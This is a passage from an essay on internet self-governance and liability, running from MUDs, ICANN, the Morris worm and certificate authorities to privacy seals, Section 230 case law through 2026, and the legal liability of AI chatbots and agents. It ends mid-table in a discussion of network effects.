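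Players voted on what should happen to troublemakers, but a handful of wizards had to carry out the decisions and take the abuse. The players gave the wizards new duties without protecting them, so the wizards eventually quit. This probably explains why Curtis gave up on an experiment that he had started and wanted to succeed. Chung and colleagues correctly concluded that online authority ultimately belongs to whoever owns the machine, but that doesn't explain his decision.

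The exit claim, that users who can leave will keep rule-makers honest, has a little more support here. Chung and colleagues report the common belief that wizards must treat players well or lose them to rival worlds, and Curtis still promised to listen when he took back power. But Chung and colleagues also noticed that players who have spent years building a character are reluctant to abandon it.

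### From Jon Postel to ICANN

Domain names needed more central control than Usenet did. When someone types a name such as example.com, the computer asks a nearby name server for the matching numerical address. That server either answers or refers the computer to another server. The root servers, at the top of the system, list the machines responsible for each ending, such as .com. Many servers keep copies of this list, but the copies need one original, or the same name could lead to different places.

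For years, Jon Postel effectively decided what went on that list. He had a government contract, but the engineers who ran the root servers followed him mainly because they trusted him. Few people objected while names were free and hardly anyone wanted them. In 1995, Network Solutions, which registered names under an agreement with the National Science Foundation, began charging $50 a year, and trademark owners started fighting over names. Postel and his allies drew up a plan for new domain endings and competing registration companies, but the US government wouldn't accept it.

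On January 28, 1998, Postel asked the operators of eight root servers to copy the list from his computer instead of from Network Solutions, and they did. Ira Magaziner, the White House adviser who had led work on the Clinton administration's Framework, told him to undo it. Postel did so within days and described the change as a test.

Later that year the administration handed the job to a new non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), under an agreement with the Commerce Department. ICANN was supposed to develop ways for "members of the Internet community" to influence and appeal its decisions, but nobody knew who counted as a member, a question Chung and colleagues raised at the time. In 2000 ICANN let internet users elect five directors, then dropped the elections.

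ICANN does have a sanction, which is the loss of a domain name. Since 1999, anyone who registers a .com name has had to agree to a private procedure for trademark disputes. A trademark owner can win the name by showing that it is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. The loser can still go to court. The system has kept a single worldwide list of names, and rival lists have attracted few users.

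Some of that success comes from coordination, because a name that only a few people can reach is nearly worthless. But the protocol game in the table benefits both networks equally, so it doesn't show how people choose between arrangements that favor different players. Everyone wanted one list, but they disagreed about who should control it. The US government settled that question and kept a supervisory role until 2016.

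### The worm, and protocols that believed everyone

On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. It got in by guessing passwords, using a debugging feature that many administrators had left on in their mail software, and exploiting a bug in a service that showed who was logged in. Each copy checked whether a machine already had the worm, but Morris had programmed one in seven to stay anyway. So many copies built up that machines became unusable. The usual estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, though that was a rough guess even then.

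The cleanup is a good example of self-governance. Engineers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere took the program apart overnight and were publishing fixes the next day. They didn't need orders, because they all wanted their machines working again.

Prevention was harder, because a careless administrator saved time while some of the harm fell on other people's machines. The Defense Department funded a center at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to future attacks. The Internet Activities Board, which oversaw the engineers' work, published a memo in January 1989 that called disrupting the internet unethical, but it had no power to punish anyone. A federal court convicted Morris under a 1986 computer crime law and sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000.

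The worm relied on mistakes in particular programs, which engineers could fix. Email and routing were harder to fix because their protocols had no way to check whether a message was genuine. SMTP, which dates from 1982, let a sender put any address in the "From" line. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), first published in 1989, to announce which addresses they can reach. Neighboring networks generally accepted these announcements and passed them on.

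The reasons for this were understandable. The early users were mostly researchers who knew or could find one another. Encryption was slow on the computers of the time, and the engineers were trying to connect new networks, which every additional check made harder. In a 1988 paper, Clark ranked the internet's design goals. Keeping track of who used the network's resources came last, and security wasn't on the list.

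The drawbacks became clear later. In April 1997 a small provider in Florida mistakenly announced that it was the best route to a large part of the internet, and traffic sent to its network was lost. In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a false route to YouTube's addresses, but the announcement leaked abroad, and YouTube was unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

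Repairs to email took decades:

- **SPF** (2006) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** (2007) lets the owner's server sign each message, so that the receiver can detect forgeries and changes.
- **DMARC** (2012) lets the owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails these checks, and ties the checks to the address that the reader sees.

Even then, using them was voluntary for most senders. In February 2024, 42 years after SMTP, Google and Yahoo began requiring all three of anyone sending large volumes of mail to their users.

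Securing routing took about as long. Since 2011, the regional organizations that hand out internet addresses have let address owners publish signed records of which network may announce their addresses. These records did not cover more than half of IPv4 routes until 2024, and they have no effect unless other networks check them.

The incentives resemble those for spam. A network that checks its neighbors' routing announcements pays for the equipment and staff, while much of the benefit goes to strangers whose traffic no longer gets lost. A bank that signs its mail gains little until the companies that receive it check the signature. Engineers had designed reasonable fixes for these problems long before most networks adopted them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses the internet's early years as an example of how early design choices can shape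 a system for a long time. The people now writing protocols for AI agents have to decide how much checking to build in from the start.

### Web certificates

Web security has the same kind of externality but a different result. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs proof that the site belongs to the bank. A company called a certificate authority checks this and issues a digital certificate. Each browser maker keeps a list of authorities whose certificates its browser accepts. Any authority on the list can vouch for any website, so one careless authority can endanger people who have never heard of it.

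In July 2011 an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar noticed the break-in but didn't tell the public. Someone used the Google certificate to spy on users at about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. The spying came to light in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which kept its own record of which authorities could issue certificates for Google's sites.

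Google, Mozilla and Microsoft quickly stopped trusting DigiNotar. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first made an exception for certificates the government used, but it withdrew the exception within days. DigiNotar was bankrupt by September 20.

Symantec was a much harder case because it was one of the largest certificate authorities. In 2015 Google found that Symantec's staff had issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission. Google made Symantec record all its new certificates in public logs. In 2017 Google concluded that Symantec had also supervised its partners badly. Symantec disputed how many certificates were faulty, but Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop accepting its certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, and in October 2018 Chrome stopped trusting the last of Symantec's old certificates.

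The rule-makers here were private companies, and no law required them to act. They could exclude an authority with little harm to themselves, and exclusion was fatal to the authority because nearly everyone used one of a few browsers. That concentration fits poorly with the dispersion claim, the 1990s belief that power online would stay spread out. With five hundred popular browsers, a careless authority could have survived exclusion from a few.

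### Privacy seals: a case that does not fit

Privacy was the area where the White House had relied most on companies to govern themselves. In March 1998, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, surveyed more than 1,400 websites. The FTC reported that of the 674 sites sampled to represent all US commercial sites, 92% collected personal information, 14% gave any notice of what they did with it, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. Of the children's sites, 89% collected information from children and fewer than 10% gave parents any control. Congress passed a children's privacy law that year, but the FTC gave companies more time to address other privacy problems themselves.

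Mary Culnan, a Georgetown University professor, ran similar surveys in 1999, and the FTC repeated its own in early 2000. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) compares the results. The four practices in the last row are telling people what a site does with their data, giving them a choice about it, letting them see and correct the data, and keeping it secure.

| Share of sites | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
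| Any privacy statement, broad sample | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Any privacy statement, busiest sites | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| All four practices at least in part, broad sample | not measured | 10% | 20% |

The first row makes progress look faster than it was, because the 1998 sample included small sites and the later ones covered only sites with many visitors. The second row is a fairer comparison and still shows improvement. But the scoring was generous, because a site got credit for a privacy statement even if it said only that its order form was secure.

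In 2000, even among the busiest sites, only 42% met all four standards at least in part. Companies had done the easy part, posting a statement, but had done much less to limit what they did with data. They did this while the government was threatening to step in, so it isn't clear that they would have done as much on their own. In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a general online privacy law, which Congress did not pass.

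Industry also tried to protect privacy through software. *W3C Activities Related to the US "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce"* (Reagle, 1997) described how closely the White House's plans matched those of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the web's standards. One W3C project would let a browser compare a site's privacy practices with the user's preferences. It became a standard in 2002, and Microsoft's browser used it to decide which cookies to block. The W3C was good at getting people to agree on a format, but it couldn't make sites fill it in honestly, and nobody checked whether they did. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined the short machine-readable policies of 33,139 sites and found errors in 11,176 of them.

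Privacy seals were supposed to be the main way to enforce privacy promises. A company such as TRUSTe would check a site's practices, let the site display its seal, and take the seal away if the site broke the rules. In 2000, only 8% of sites in the broad sample displayed any seal, compared with 45% of the busiest sites.

The ability to exclude was not enough to make the seals work, even for the sites that had them. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) cites a count showing that TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in its first ten years. From January 2003, TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints and decided that none of them required a member to change anything.

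Edelman, an economist at Harvard, also tested whether the seal told visitors anything. His reasoning was that a seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman identified untrustworthy sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites, signed up for their mailing lists and installed their programs to see what happened. In a sample of more than 500,000 sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site less. One certified site's privacy policy let it share email addresses with third parties, and an address that testers gave it received 485 emails a week from many different senders.

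TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when he first published it, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor's tests covered things that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending lots of email. These are fair reasons to doubt the exact figures, but they don't explain why TRUSTe almost never withdrew a seal.

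Money probably explains why TRUSTe was less willing to punish than Google. TRUSTe's income came from the sites it certified, so expelling one meant losing a customer, while the people an expulsion would have protected paid nothing. Google loses no revenue when it drops a certificate authority, and if it keeps a dangerous one, its own users suffer and may switch browsers. So a private enforcer needs a reason to punish as well as the power to do it. Money isn't a complete explanation, because websites also paid BBBOnline, a rival seal program, and Edelman found that its stricter seal had a little value.

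Edelman suggested that a worthless seal could survive because some visitors are slow to learn to ignore it or never do. If all visitors had learned quickly, sites should have stopped paying for it. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies that wanted to avoid regulation, and later members could profit from the reputation those companies had created.

In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. Under a settlement that the FTC (2015) made final the following March, TRUSTe paid $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its checks again. Because the FTC's case was about deception, the order held TRUSTe to its promises but did not require it to set a higher standard for the sites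 that bought its seal.

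## 1995 to 2026: Section 230 and what it changed

The FTC could pursue TRUSTe because TRUSTe had broken its own promises. But an online service that carries a user's attack on someone else has usually promised the victim nothing. The victim may still want to sue the service, because the attacker is often anonymous and rarely has much money. In the 1990s, American judges had to decide whether the service was liable.

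### Two libel cases

American libel law already treated newspapers and bookshops differently. A newspaper is liable for the libels it prints because its editors choose the contents. A bookshop can't check everything on its shelves, so it is liable only if it knew about a libel or had reason to know. Lawyers call the newspaper a publisher and the bookshop a distributor.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor. One of its forums carried *Rumorville*, a newsletter about journalists that an outside company wrote and uploaded. CompuServe won because it didn't review the newsletter before subscribers could read it and had no reason to know of the alleged libel.

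Prodigy, a rival service that marketed itself to families, was less fortunate. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its Money Talk board accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, of fraud. Prodigy had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words, and board leaders who could delete posts. In May 1995 a New York judge ruled that these efforts made Prodigy a publisher. (Stratton Oakmont's founders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

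After the two cases, the safest policy for a service was not to read or delete anything users posted. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described this in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) as "a perverse incentive not to moderate any offensive content."

### What Congress wrote

Chris Cox, a Republican congressman, and Ron Wyden, a Democratic one, introduced a bill in 1995 to remove that incentive. EFF's *Section 230* (2019), a leaflet from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that Barlow helped to found, traces the bill's key sentence into the Telecommunications Act of 1996. This was the same act that provoked Barlow's Declaration. The text is in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, and its central provisions are these:

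- **(c)(1)** stops courts from treating a service or a user "as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.
- **(c)(2)(A)** protects a service that removes material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable."
- **(c)(2)(B)** protects those who give other people the technical means to block such material.

Prodigy would have won under (c)(1), because a user wrote the post. The protection in (c)(2)(A) covers complaints from people whose posts the service deleted.

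Protection therefore depends a lot on who provided the information. The definition in (f)(3) covers anyone responsible for creating or developing it "in whole or in part," so more than one party can count as its provider. A website can be protected for a user's photograph but not for the caption its own staff wrote.

The immunity does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law. States can enforce their own laws that are consistent with it. Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018.

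Congress put a version of the growth claim into Section 230, 17 months before the White House published its Framework. Congress found that online services had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation" and said it wanted to keep the market that way. But Section 230 was itself a government intervention, since it overrode state libel law in favor of one industry.

### Zeran v. AOL

On April 25, 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on AOL for T-shirts with jokes about the bombing. It gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. He received death threats, and at one point the phone rang about every two minutes. AOL took the post down, but new ones appeared. Zeran sued AOL, arguing that it had removed the posts too slowly and should have posted a retraction.

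Zeran accepted that AOL was not a publisher, but argued that it was a distributor, like the bookshop, and that he had called to tell it about the libel. In November 1997 a federal appeals court rejected this argument. The judges reasoned that passing on a libel is a way of publishing it, so distributor liability is a kind of publisher liability, which (c)(1) rules out.

They also considered what would happen if a complaint could make a service liable. The service would have to investigate each complaint quickly, and deleting the post would be cheaper, so anyone could silence a critic by complaining. A service that looked for bad posts would also find more of them and so run more risk, which was the problem with the Prodigy ruling.

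Other courts followed *Zeran*, so a service can leave a post up even after it learns that the post is false and harmful. In 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the judges had read too much into the statute, which never mentions distributors. But the wording allows *Zeran*'s reading, and the judges were probably right about how services would respond to complaints.

Courts did limit Section 230's immunity. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates, had no immunity for a questionnaire that made users state their sex and sexual orientation, because the site had written the questions. It kept its immunity for a blank box where users could write what they liked. A service that loses immunity can still defend itself like any other defendant, and Roommates.com won in 2012, when the same court decided that fair housing law doesn't cover the choice of a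 housemate.

### The argument over incentives

The case for Section 230 starts from the fact that a single post is worth little to the service that hosts it. Suppose a restaurant review earns a website ten cents in advertising. The restaurant's owner threatens to sue, and the website's lawyer estimates a 1% chance of a $50,000 bill. Keeping the review up then has an expected cost of $500, so the website deletes it, whether or not it is true. If it is true, diners lose a useful warning, but that loss costs the website nothing.

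Section 230 matters most for services without a legal department. Doctorow (2026) argues in *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever* that small, well-managed communities are especially vulnerable to legal threats, and that Facebook would stay dominant if they shut down.

The argument against Section 230 is also about accounts. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend put fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and by Herrick's count more than a thousand men came to his home and workplace looking for sex. He and others complained to Grindr many times. When he sued, the courts dismissed the case, mostly because of Section 230. A safeguard that cost Grindr $10,000 and spared other people $1 million of harm would benefit society, but it could still be a bad investment for Grindr if those people can't sue.

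Both arguments are about externalities. A liable service ignores the value to everyone else of the posts it deletes, while an immune one ignores the harm done by the posts it keeps. Concern for reputation and advertisers reduces this harm, but probably not for someone like Herrick, whom most Grindr users never heard of.

In 2017 the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes proposed a compromise that would keep the immunity only for services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses they know about. But whether steps are reasonable depends on facts, which courts settle late in a lawsuit, after the expensive stages, so a small forum that had behaved well would still have to pay to prove it.

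### How often services win, and what it costs

Services that claim immunity under Section 230 sometimes lose. In 2010 David Ardia, a law professor, published a study of all 184 court decisions under the law. More than a third of the claims survived the defense, and courts took nearly a year on average to rule on it. Jeff Kosseff, another legal scholar, read 27 decisions from mid-2015 to mid-2016 and found that courts denied full immunity in about half.

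In 2020 the Internet Association, then the main lobby for large online companies, reviewed more than 500 decisions and reported that Section 230 was the main ground for only 42% of them. It wanted to show that the law did not give companies blanket immunity, and many of the plaintiffs would have lost even without it.

None of these counts includes lawsuits that people never filed because a lawyer told them Section 230 made the case hopeless, so the counts understate the law's effect on both good and bad claims.

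For a small service, the cost of winning a lawsuit matters more than the odds of winning it. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, has estimated that an early motion to dismiss costs $15,000 to $80,000. Going through discovery, when each side has to hand over documents, can cost $500,000.

### Did immunity bring investment?

The claim that light liability spurred growth requires evidence that it led people to build and fund companies. A 2017 study by the consultancy NERA estimated that weakening the protections for online services would eliminate 425,000 jobs and $44 billion of output a year in the United States. The Internet Association paid for the study. The figures also come from a model that assumes how companies would react, so they aren't evidence that companies would react that way.

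Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard, used a better design. In 2008 an appeals court ruled that Cablevision could let customers store television recordings on the company's machines without infringing copyright. Lerner compared venture capital investment in cloud computing in the United States with that in Europe, where the ruling didn't apply. He estimated that American companies gained an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years. This is decent evidence that a more lenient liability rule attracts investment, though a technology trade group funded the study, and it covers only one ruling, made during a financial crisis. The ruling also concerned copyright, which Section 230 doesn't cover.

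That exception allows a comparison within the United States. Under a 1998 copyright law, a service that hosts users' files generally keeps its protection only if it removes infringing material when the owner complains. Zeran wanted a similar rule for libel. In 2016 Jennifer Urban and colleagues examined a random sample drawn from 108 million removal requests. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity, and about 4% named material that clearly wasn't the work in question.

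The judges in *Zeran* were right that some people would misuse complaints. But YouTube, which depends on uploaded video, became enormous under the copyright rule, so a complaint rule doesn't stop a service from growing. The European Union has applied a similar rule to all illegal content since 2000. American platforms grew there too, although Europe produced few of its own. Europe also had less venture capital and many smaller national markets, so the liability rule can't explain the whole difference.

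### FOSTA

In April 2018 Congress narrowed the immunity for the first time, with a law known as FOSTA. The law mainly targeted Backpage, a classified advertising site. Two years earlier an appeals court had used Section 230 to dismiss a suit against Backpage by young women who said traffickers had advertised them there as children.

FOSTA let trafficking victims sue websites and let states prosecute the sites in some cases. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution. The U.S. Code records Congress's view that such sites "have been reckless" and that Section 230 was never meant to protect them.

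FOSTA, the 2018 law that narrowed Section 230 to fight online sex trafficking, looks like a natural experiment because researchers can compare the market before and after. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the final vote, saying it couldn't take the risk without jeopardizing its other services. Most of those ads had nothing to do with trafficking, so the closure was the over-deletion that supporters of Section 230 had predicted.

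But the FBI seized Backpage on April 6, 2018, five days before the president signed FOSTA. The FBI used older criminal laws, which Section 230 had never blocked. Anything that changed after that month could be the result of the seizure, the new law or both.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had charged the new crime in one case in almost three years. Prosecutors told the GAO that the law was new and that they were already succeeding with charges such as racketeering and money laundering. No court had awarded a victim damages under the new provision. The GAO also found that the sites had scattered and many had moved abroad, which made evidence harder to collect.

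Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers online, and about 72% said their finances had become less stable. The sample was small and self-selected, and the survey can't separate the effects of FOSTA from those of losing Backpage.

FOSTA is reasonable evidence against making a whole line of business legally dangerous and expecting companies to clean it up, because a company like Craigslist can leave that business instead. It is weaker evidence about a duty of care, which a company could meet without leaving.

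### From posts to product design

Since about 2021, lawyers have had more success suing services over the features they built. Snapchat once had a filter that displayed a user's speed, and some young users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 mph. In 2017, three young men died in a car that had reached 123 mph. Their parents argued that the filter was a dangerous product. The Ninth Circuit let the suit go ahead in 2021 because Snap could have met its duty without changing anything its users posted.

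Courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers a platform's recommendations. Federal appeals courts in New York (2019) and Virginia (2025) ruled that it did, treating Facebook's choice of what to show people as part of publishing. In 2024, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and therefore not covered, in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after the app showed her videos of a "blackout challenge." The Supreme Court heard a case that raised the question in 2023 but decided it on other grounds.

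About 2,400 lawsuits now depend on where courts draw the line between designing a platform and publishing content. The suits claim that Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat harmed young people, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026). The federal trial judge ruled that Section 230 barred some claims about particular features but let others continue. Meta tried to appeal immediately.

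In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal without deciding the design question. It held that Section 230 is a defense against liability and gives no right to avoid a trial, so a company that fails to get a claim dismissed must usually wait until the case ends to appeal.

In the EFF post *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) argues that the ruling will lead services without Meta's money to delete users' speech to avoid long lawsuits. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) also criticizes the ruling, arguing that Section 230's main benefit was getting bad cases thrown out early.

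They are right about the value of early dismissal, but the ruling does not abolish it. The ruling affects only cases in which the trial judge has already refused to dismiss, and a company can still ask that judge for permission to appeal early. Judges also continued to dismiss cases. In September, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*, a California judge used Section 230 to reject a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe, though the plaintiffs could amend the claim.

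The immunity also still affects people far outside the United States. *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, a law blog post, describes a 2026 ruling in a suit against Meta over harm in Myanmar. The plaintiffs asked the court to apply Myanmar's law, which has no such immunity. The judges refused, though they criticized Section 230.

### Juries, settlements and bills

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Meta replied that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. This is a serious argument, since the platforms would not be addictive without content. But the same videos may be much easier to stop watching without autoplay and midnight notifications.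 The judge upheld the verdict, and both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

New Mexico relied on what Meta had said about itself. Section 230 is a poor defense against a claim that a company lied, because the company provided that information itself. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). A judge later added $567 million and required protective measures (Law360, *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). In October, Meta was ordered to pay a $25 billion penalty in a separate case over Facebook users' privacy (PBS News, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*, 2026).

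On August 26, about a week into a trial, Meta agreed to settle with 51 attorneys general. MLex (2026) puts the price at between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the design changes, which need a court's approval. Users under 18 would have a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent could lift. Instagram and Facebook would also stop showing these users like counts on posts.

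Meta could make these changes without reading any posts. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, Section 230 bars a claim if the only way to meet the alleged duty is to monitor what other people post, which is not the case here.

EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that Meta's settlement with the states doesn't cover the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts. Bansal's *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that Snap, Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled the next Los Angeles test case on confidential terms before a jury could decide it. A clear rule is therefore more likely to come from the appeals in the first case.

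Members of Congress have proposed both narrowing and ending the immunity. *Section 230 as a redline*, from Senator Warner's office, shows a version that would drop protection for paid content, such as advertisements, and require services to prove that they qualify for immunity. The EARN IT Act, first introduced in 2020, targets child sexual abuse material. In December 2025, Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Congress has passed none of these proposals, and judges and juries have changed the law's effect much more than legislators have.

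### Does it cover what an AI system writes?

When someone libels a neighbor on Facebook, it is clear who provided the information, but when a chatbot produces a false accusation, the provider could be the user who typed the prompt, the people who wrote the model's training data, or the developer.

Section 230 protects a service only for information that comes from someone else, and a developer whose model composed a sentence looks responsible for it at least "in part." The developer could argue that its model only rearranges other people's words at a user's request. The law offers some support, because its definition of a protected service includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content," but meeting that definition isn't enough if the developer is partly responsible for the content. Cox and Wyden both said in 2023 that they didn't think their law covers generative AI.

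Section 230 protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, so whether it covers an AI tool probably depends on the output. An AI search tool that quotes a web page word for word does what search engines have always done. If the tool merges two pages and accuses the wrong company of fraud, no other person wrote that accusation.

A Munich court has faced almost exactly this case under German law. One of Techdirt's *Liability stories*, from July 2026, reports that the court barred Google from repeating false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had confused two publishers with other companies that really were dubious. The court treated the summary as Google's own content because none of the linked pages contained the false claims.

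In the best-known American chatbot cases, courts ruled on questions other than Section 230. In May 2025 a Florida judge let Megan Garcia sue Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company had relied on the First Amendment, but the judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. The parties later settled. Also in May 2025, a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's libel suit against OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned its user that it could be wrong. In November 2025 OpenAI did include Section 230 among its defenses against a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself.

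### Does it cover what an agent does?

The defense is even weaker for agents, because Section 230 protects services from being treated as publishers, and an agent that books a room or deletes a file isn't publishing anything. The Ninth Circuit made this distinction in 2019. Santa Monica had banned HomeAway and Airbnb from taking bookings for unlicensed rentals, and the companies claimed immunity because their users wrote the listings. The court rejected that claim because the city was regulating the bookings, and the companies could leave every listing up.

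Section 230 might still protect a developer whose agent only passed on a false statement from a website, but the developer would have a harder time claiming protection for a payment the agent then made.

That leaves ordinary law. If an agent orders forty chairs instead of four, its owner will usually owe the shop for forty. Under a model law that nearly every state has adopted, software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The owner could try to recover the money from the developer, but OpenAI's 2024 terms, for example, capped its liability to a user at the greater of $100 or a year's fees.

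A company that puts an AI system in front of customers is in a weaker position than the system's developer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had wrongly described the rules for bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Strangers harmed by an agent are worst off because they have no contract with anyone involved. A company whose systems an agent breaks into would have to show that the owner or developer was careless, and courts have barely begun to define what care an agent requires. An August 2026 story in Techdirt's *Negligence stories* reports a Ninth Circuit ruling that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. It is harder to decide whether that person is the owner, the developer or someone else.

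### What insurers are doing

Companies usually manage risks like these with insurance, but little is available for AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, gives some figures:

| Company | Cover for AI risks |
|---|---|
| Testudo, a startup | About $9 million per customer |
| Armilla, another specialist | Up to $25 million |
| Munich Re, a large reinsurer | Up to $50 million |

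OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance cover. A single copyright settlement cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, and insurers told the Journal that the largest AI companies could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Testudo's chief executive says these companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it.

Ordinary business policies may not help either. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks now insured are "silent," meaning that the policy doesn't clearly include or exclude them. The company that writes the industry's standard forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more for agents. A business that uses an agent may therefore not learn whether it is covered until something goes wrong.

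If insurance were widely available, insurers could do some of a regulator's work. They pay when a customer causes harm, so unlike TRUSTe, they have a reason to charge careless companies more or turn them away. At present they mostly limit their own losses, which gives AI companies no guidance on how to be safer.

### A shield is not preemption

Parekh describes AI as an industry that never got its Section 230. AI companies could ask Congress for a similar liability shield, or for preemption, in which federal law blocks states from making their own rules on a subject. The two have different effects, but the Ninth Circuit points out that Section 230 contains some of each, since subsection (e)(3) blocks state laws that are inconsistent with the immunity.

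Suppose a state requires developers to log every purchase an agent makes, and an agent then spends a customer's savings without permission.

| Federal law | Must the developer keep the log? | Can the customer sue for carelessness? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Preemption of state AI statutes | No | Yes |
| Liability shield | Yes | No |
| Both | No | No |

The second row depends on the law's wording, which matters for the federal proposals since 2023 to block state AI laws. The federal law on medical devices blocks state "requirements," and in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that this includes duties that juries enforce. Patients therefore lost the right to bring many lawsuits, though the clause does not mention lawsuits.

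Courts can also block a suit that conflicts with federal policy. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. If Congress blocked state AI rules without setting any federal ones, there would be less federal policy for a lawsuit to conflict with. But the customer would still lack the log, which might have been the only proof of what the agent did.

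## 1998 to 2026: how the open web came to be run by a few platforms

Section 230 gives a hobbyist's forum the same immunity as Facebook, so it can't fully explain why Facebook has billions of users and the forum a few hundred. The dispersion claim held that cheap entry would keep online power spread out, and the exit claim held that users' freedom to leave would keep rule-makers accountable. Anyone can still put up a website for a few dollars a month, but a few companies gained most of the power anyway.

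Control of internet access concentrated early. Khoo (2026), in *The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet*, recalls that thousands of independent providers competed for customers in the late 1990s, and that a few large companies dominated by the mid-2000s. Khoo, a critic of the industry, blames federal decisions as well as the dot-com crash, and he has a point about the decisions. A dial-up provider needed little more than a bank of modems, because the phone company had to connect calls to anyone's number. Broadband ran over cable and phone lines, and by 2005 the Federal Communications Commission had decided that the companies that owned those lines didn't have to share them with rival providers. Starting a provider had been cheap partly because of a government rule, much as the commercial backbones had depended on government money.

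### Network effects

A network effect is the benefit that a product's users get from other people using it. Suppose a social network is worth 1 to a user for its own features, plus 2 times its share of all users:

value = 1 + 2 × share

Two rival networks start with 55% and 45% of users, so they are worth 2.1 and 1.9. Each month, a tenth of the smaller network's users move to the larger one.

| | Larger network | Smaller network |
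|---|---|---|
| Start | 55%, worth 2.1 | 45%, worth 1.9 |
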